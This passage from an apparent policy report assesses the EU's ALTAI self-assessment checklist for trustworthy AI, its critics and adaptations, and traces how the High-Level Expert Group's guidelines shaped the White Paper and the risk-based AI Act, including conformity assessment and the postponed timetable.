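Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, "strongly encouraged" applicants whose work involves AI to use ALTAI, and in 2022 Stahl and Leach expected such requests to become the norm. The Human Brain Project, SHAPES and AI-PROGNOSIS all had EU research funding, so the published cases probably overrepresent organisations whose funders take an interest in ALTAI. They provide little evidence about ordinary companies, which could also choose from the more than 40 other impact assessments suitable for AI that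 Stahl and Leach counted. Stahl and Leach also found no mechanism for collecting users' experience of ALTAI, which would have helped to count users and improve the list.

### Criticisms and a defence

Radclyffe and colleagues reviewed ALTAI in 2023 as a tool for general industry use. Their most convincing complaint is that it takes no account of risk, so a system that allocates airline seats gets the same treatment as one that controls the aircraft. The SHAPES partners raised the same objection, and the Norwegian platform's stop button is a mild example of the problem.

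Radclyffe and colleagues also want allowances for an organisation's size and for how far along it is with AI. Without these allowances, a start-up, or a large firm running its first small trial, will get low scores that are reasonable for its stage, and may decide not to publish them or not to use ALTAI at all. The point about trials is sound, but weighting by risk would mostly address it, since a trial without real users can do little harm. Size is a weaker reason for an allowance, because a misdiagnosis by a start-up's software can hurt a patient as much as one by a large company's.

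They also propose counting the fundamental rights assessment towards the result and letting organisations see how they compare with their peers, as they can with credit ratings. A manager who learns that competitors do better has a commercial reason to act. However, peer comparison needs scores that mean the same thing from one company to the next. If other assessors disagree as much as the four in Norway did, a league table of ALTAI scores would partly rank companies by how lenient their assessors were.

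Radclyffe and colleagues also object that companies assess themselves, and would prefer independent auditors, as in accounting. The Norwegian company, however, scored itself lower than one of the outside analysts did. It gave itself 1 to 1.5 on five of the seven requirements, while the analyst gave it about 3 on most. The company was anonymous and had nothing to gain from a good result. A supplier using its diagram to try to win a contract would have more reason to score itself generously.

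ALTAI also has no method for deciding between requirements that conflict, and Tokas and colleagues consider this lack of help a major weakness. The AI-PROGNOSIS team faced a conflict between privacy and fairness, both of which ALTAI asks about. The team needed data on ethnicity and socioeconomic status to check whether its predictions were fair to different groups, but data protection law and ethical review prohibited or discouraged collecting it.

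Despite their criticisms, Radclyffe and colleagues thought ALTAI was a great step forward because it moved the debate from principles to procedures, covered nearly every issue they considered important (effects on market competition were an exception), and gave organisations somewhere to start. The case studies mostly support this assessment, but not Radclyffe and colleagues' further claim that ALTAI turns the quality of governance into an objective number.

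In ALTAI's defence, the expert group never offered it as a certificate, as its disclaimer makes clear. Stahl and Leach similarly see the list as a way to make people aware of problems, alongside laws, standards and audits. On this view, disagreement between assessors is useful because it gives them something to discuss, and Tokas and colleagues recommend that teams write their differences down. But this only works if assessors meet rather than fill in the list alone, and it doesn't explain why the tool produces numerical scores. A list of disagreements and unanswered questions would be a better basis for discussion than scores.

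### Attempts at repair

Tokas and colleagues proposed letting users state how confident they are in each answer and carrying that uncertainty through to the recommendations. Borg and colleagues wanted separate versions of ALTAI for different stages of development. They also wanted groups of ethicists and engineers to adapt the list to fields such as medicine, finance and cars.

Health care has gone furthest in this direction. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* sets out what an organisation should demonstrate for each requirement and gives examples of evidence. For human oversight, these include training materials for users and a way for clinicians to overrule the system. For robustness, they include reports from people who tried to break the system. Amram and colleagues had argued that a yes or no answer is not enough, and that designers should justify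 choosing one safeguard over another. Asking for evidence also helps with the problem of companies assessing themselves, because an outsider can check a test report much more easily than a "yes".

Z-Inspection gives the job of assessing an AI system to a team with varied expertise. *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Vetter, Amann and colleagues, 2023) describes how the method's developers used it on four medical systems and one that monitors heathland from satellite images. The paper recommends a team of 10 to 20 people, including specialists in the field, engineers, lawyers, ethicists and representatives of users. The team works through situations in which people would use the system, asks the owners for evidence of what it can do, and describes any problems in its own words before sorting them under the expert group's seven requirements. This order lets the team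 find problems that no checklist question mentions. In one case, experts disagreed over a tool for detecting skin cancer, which led its owners to refine the tool's main goal.

This deals with gaps in expertise much better than ALTAI does, but it takes a lot of people's time. One case involved more than 40 experts, who identified over 50 issues. The assessments are also only partly independent. Members work unpaid and keep outside suppliers off the team, but Vetter and colleagues describe all five cases as self-assessments in which the systems' owners took part.

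More recent adaptations connect ALTAI with the AI Act. Saad and colleagues spread the seven requirements over six stages of AI-PROGNOSIS, from design to external validation and governance. They matched ALTAI's procedures to duties in the Act, such as keeping technical documentation, managing risk and monitoring a system after release, and they plan to add compliance checkpoints. A legal duty gives companies a reason to do this work that a voluntary checklist does not, but a tool built around the Act may leave out whatever the Act does not require. Vetter and colleagues expected, for example, that the question of whether AI is the right solution to the problem would be left out.

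## How much of the group's work passed into the EU's risk-based law?

The group's influence on the AI Act is easiest to document in the requirements for high-risk systems, because the Commission named the Ethics Guidelines as their source. The Act's best-known feature, sorting AI systems by risk, is harder to trace to the group. The group proposed it in June 2019, almost two years before the Commission published a draft law, but others were proposing much the same thing, and EU product safety law already worked in a similar way.

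### Risk classes and prescriptive rules

Ní Cheallacháin reports that the High-Level Expert Group on AI suggested "risk classes" in the governance chapter of the Recommendations, so that regulation would be proportionate to the risk. For systems with unacceptable risks, the group wanted a precautionary approach, under which governments may restrict something that could do serious harm before they have proof that it will. The same chapter covers the review of existing EU laws and the possible compulsory assessment.

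Risk classes are compatible with the group's warning against "unnecessarily prescriptive regulation" if the classes determine which systems need rules and the warning is about how lawmakers write those rules. For example, a law can require the maker of a hiring tool to test it for bias but let the maker choose the test. Risk classes also limit regulation because the rules don't apply to most systems.

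If an assessment is compulsory, someone has to decide what counts as passing, and the answer soon becomes detailed. The group avoided this difficulty by only asking governments to "consider" a compulsory assessment. It also did not fix the number of risk classes or the boundaries between them, so the Commission still had to do most of the design work.

### The White Paper of February 2020

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) came out five months before the final ALTAI, so only the draft list and the pilot could have shaped it. The Commission acknowledged that the group was still revising the list.

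In the paper, the Commission reported as a "key result" of the pilot feedback that existing law already reflected a number of the seven requirements, but in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. Some transparency rules did exist. As the Commission noted elsewhere in the paper, the GDPR already required organisations to tell people about certain automated decisions.

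The evidence for this claim is thin, however. The Commission did not name the sectors or say how many respondents had pointed to these gaps, and the pilot tested a checklist, which is a poor way to survey EU law. The group's own summary of the feedback lists the relation to existing rules as an area that needed work, which fits the Commission's account but does not confirm it. In the White Paper, the Commission also called the pilot's 350 stakeholders "organisations" but gave no breakdown.

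The borrowing is clearest in the list of possible requirements for high-risk systems, which the Commission said it had drawn up "taking into account" the group's guidelines. The list has six items:

- training data
- data and record-keeping
- information for users and the public
- robustness and accuracy
- human oversight
- special rules for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places

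Record-keeping, information and oversight correspond to the three gaps that the Commission said it had found through the pilot. The Commission's examples of oversight also resemble the arrangements later covered in ALTAI. A person might approve each result before it takes effect, review it afterwards, or monitor the system and be able to switch it off.

The Commission did not credit the group in the same way for the risk-based approach. The White Paper argues that a law should be effective without being "excessively prescriptive", which is very close to the group's language, but it does not mention the Recommendations. The Commission's website lists the White Paper among the initiatives for which the group's recommendations "served as resources". This confirms that officials used the recommendations but does not show what they took from them.

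Unlike the Recommendations, the White Paper has only two classes, high-risk and everything else. A system would normally be high-risk if significant risks were likely both in its sector and from its particular use. Healthcare might be such a sector, but a fault in a hospital's appointment system would not usually justify legislation. Recruitment and remote biometric identification would count as high-risk in any sector.

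The Commission was firmer than the group on assessment. It thought high-risk systems would need a compulsory check before they went on the market, and suggested a voluntary quality label for other systems. It was weaker on prohibition, as it left out the group's proposed ban on mass scoring and promised only a public debate about when, if ever, the use of biometric identification was justified.

Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, gives the group some credit for the law's existence. The Commission had no new regulation in mind when it set up the group in 2018. Smuha attributes the change of course to the legal gaps that the group identified, pressure from civil society for binding duties, and some companies' desire for legal certainty. Smuha coordinated the group's work while at the Commission, and so saw events closely but is not a neutral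 source. Ursula von der Leyen, who became Commission President in December 2019, had also promised a coordinated European approach to AI's human and ethical implications.

### From policy options to a draft law

More than 1,250 stakeholders commented on the White Paper. The Commission then compared five options in an impact assessment, which it published with its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021:

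1. A voluntary labelling scheme
2. Separate rules for particular sectors or problems
3. Binding requirements for high-risk systems only
4. Binding requirements for high-risk systems, with voluntary codes of conduct for others
5. Binding requirements for all AI systems, whatever their risk

The Commission chose binding requirements for high-risk systems plus voluntary codes, mainly because it considered this combination proportionate. A voluntary label would do nothing about a dangerous system whose maker did not want one, and rules for every system would impose costs on the makers of harmless ones. Separate rules for each sector could leave gaps and inconsistencies. The Commission expected its chosen option to protect safety and fundamental rights where they were most at risk and to keep compliance costs down elsewhere.

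This is close to what the group had recommended, but the Commission's impact assessment is unreliable on ALTAI's part in it. The Commission wrote that ALTAI had made the seven requirements operational in the pilot, but participants had tested only the draft list.

The most explicit acknowledgement of the group's work is in the proposal's explanatory memorandum, where the Commission stated that the requirements for high-risk systems derived from the Ethics Guidelines and that many diligent companies already met these requirements. It added that they were largely consistent with other international recommendations and principles, so the Guidelines may not be their only source. The memorandum does not link individual articles to particular questions on the checklist.

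### The seven requirements in the Act

The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, after three years of negotiation. The Act mentions the group in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose but impose no duties of their own. Under recital 7, the rules for high-risk systems should take the Ethics Guidelines into account. *Recital 27*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists all seven requirements but calls them "non-binding ethical principles". Lawmakers encouraged their use in designing AI and in drafting voluntary codes and standards. Neither recital mentions the Recommendations or ALTAI.

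The description "non-binding" is correct for the Guidelines themselves, but it understates how much of their content appears in the Act's binding articles. The matches below are by subject, since the Act itself does not pair its articles with the seven requirements:

| Requirement | Main articles | Status for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14 (human oversight); 26 (duties of deployers) | Binding |
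| Technical robustness and safety | 9 (risk management); 15 (accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity) | Binding |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 (data governance) | Binding on data quality; privacy remains mainly a matter for the GDPR |
| Transparency | 11 to 13 (documentation, logs, information for deployers); 50 (disclosure); 86 (explanation of decisions) | Binding, but much of the information goes to deployers and regulators |
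| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10 (bias in data); 16 (accessibility); 95 (voluntary codes) | Partly binding; diverse teams and stakeholder participation are voluntary |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 26 (informing workers); 95 (voluntary codes) | Largely voluntary |
| Accountability | 17 (quality management); 27 (rights assessment); 72 (monitoring after release); 85 (complaints) | Mostly binding, but with no general duty to design in redress |

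Of the group's concerns, environmental well-being carried over least into the AI Act. Under Article 95, the authorities encourage voluntary codes of conduct, which can cover elements of the Ethics Guidelines, environmental sustainability, AI literacy, inclusive design and the protection of vulnerable people. Providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, must document the models' energy consumption, but the Act sets no limit on it. Employers must inform staff before using a high-risk system in the workplace, whereas the group had wanted workers to be consulted and to help with the design.

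Fairness is partly binding because lawmakers treated it largely as a data problem. Under Article 10, providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The version adopted in 2024 also allows them to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, for this purpose under strict conditions. The Act thus at least addresses the conflict between privacy and fairness that the developers of the Parkinson's disease tool faced.

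The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 seems to derive directly from ALTAI's first step, but their resemblance is the only evidence. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not require such an assessment, and the European Parliament pressed for it during the negotiations. The duty is also fairly narrow. According to Smuha, it applies when public authorities use high-risk systems, and when anyone uses them to evaluate creditworthiness or set insurance prices. Private organisations that provide public services must also carry out the assessment. A retailer that uses a tool to rank job applications would not have to, even though the Act classes the tool as high-risk.

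Some of the group's other ideas reappear in the Act in altered form. The Act bans certain kinds of social scoring, requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines, and provides for a regulatory sandbox in each member state. The Commission had cited the group's definition of AI in the White Paper, but the definition in the final Act is much closer to that of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

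### Where the risk-based design came from

*What Does AI Success Look Like? (2026)* describes the Act's four levels of risk. Article 5 prohibits practices with unacceptable risks, Articles 6 to 15 regulate high-risk systems, Article 50 imposes transparency duties on systems with limited risks, and other systems count as minimal risk. General-purpose models have separate rules, which lawmakers added after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The group had little influence on those rules, since it had finished its work more than two years before that release.

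The four levels were more likely modeled on a scheme from the Data Ethics Commission, which advised the German government. In October 2019, this commission proposed five levels of regulation, from no rules for the most harmless systems to a complete ban on the most dangerous, and the European Commission cited the scheme in the White Paper. The final Act, with bans at the top and no new duties at the bottom, resembles the German scheme more than the White Paper's two classes. But the expert group had proposed risk classes and a ban four months before the German report, so we can't tell from the resemblance alone who influenced whom.

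Product safety law is the best-documented source for the way the Act operates. Smuha calls the Act "a product safety legislation at heart", and recital 9 ties it to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general system of product rules. Under that system, manufacturers check their products against legal requirements before selling them, and technical standards supply the detail. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) analysed the draft against four decades of such regimes. They thought different rules for different levels of risk made sense, but worried about enforcement and that the draft could override legitimate national AI policy.

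Much of what the Act requires of high-risk systems seems to come from the Ethics Guidelines, and the method of checking compliance from product safety law. The group helped make a risk-based approach the expected one, but the EU might well have adopted that approach without the group.

Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, supports risk-based regulation but argues that important parts of the AI Act depart from it. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Yet Ebers argues that it rests on little empirical evidence, doesn't properly weigh risks against benefits, and puts systems into closed categories. Two hiring tools may therefore face the same duties even if one is much more likely to do harm.

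An earlier version of the paper discloses that Ebers had support from CCIA Europe, a technology industry association whose members have an interest in lighter rules. The argument does not depend on this support. In *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, Grozdanovski and De Cooman reach the related conclusion that empirical knowledge played relatively little part in the Act's design. The pilot could not have supplied the missing evidence, because it collected opinions on a checklist and did not measure how often AI systems cause harm.

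The objection to closed categories is weaker. A company needs to know which duties will apply to a system before building it, and a fresh calculation of risk for each system would make this harder. The Act is also somewhat flexible, since the EU can update its lists of high-risk systems, and some listed systems can be exempted from the duties if they pose no significant risk. Even Ebers thinks the problems can be fixed with tools already in the Act. Rough categories are also an improvement on ALTAI, which doesn't weight its questions by risk.

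### Self-assessment with legal consequences

Much of the Act still relies on self-assessment. Article 43 lets the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, do their own conformity assessments. The provider checks its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that the design process matches the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark also used on toys and electrical goods, and registers the system in an EU database.

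Outside assessors have a larger role for some other systems. Providers of biometric systems generally need one if they have not fully applied the official technical standards. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through the product's existing assessment procedure, which often involves an outside body. The European Commission had argued in the White Paper that independent assessment would increase trust and ensure objectivity, and had suggested that bodies designated by member states carry it out. The final law relies more on providers' own judgement than that passage suggests.

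An internal check under the Act is still very different from filling in ALTAI, which carries no comparable penalties for an organisation that scores itself generously. Providers under the Act must keep their documentation for the authorities, who can investigate and penalise them. Most breaches of the high-risk duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and prohibited practices carry fines of up to €35 million or 7%.

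An analysis published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute described the draft law's system as "mostly self-certification" against technical standards. A provider that met the state of the art could say it had reduced a risk as far as possible. The analysis questioned whether standards bodies, or the large companies whose practices shape the state of the art, had the expertise or political legitimacy to decide which risks to fundamental rights are acceptable.

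The objection is most serious for fairness, where well-informed assessors can disagree. A standard would make their answers more uniform, but it would not show that its definition of fairness was the right one. Because meeting an official standard creates a presumption of compliance, the people who write it have much influence over what counts as compliance.

### The current timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply two years later. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement now apply from 2 December 2027. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products such as toys, lifts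 and medical devices. The amendment did not change the list of stand-alone high-risk uses, but it took AI in machinery out of the high-risk regime.

The EU postponed only part of the Act. The original prohibitions have applied since February 2025. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes two more, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026. The duties that most resemble the group's seven requirements do not apply yet, so for another year a company can sell a hiring tool in the EU without completing the Act's conformity assessment.
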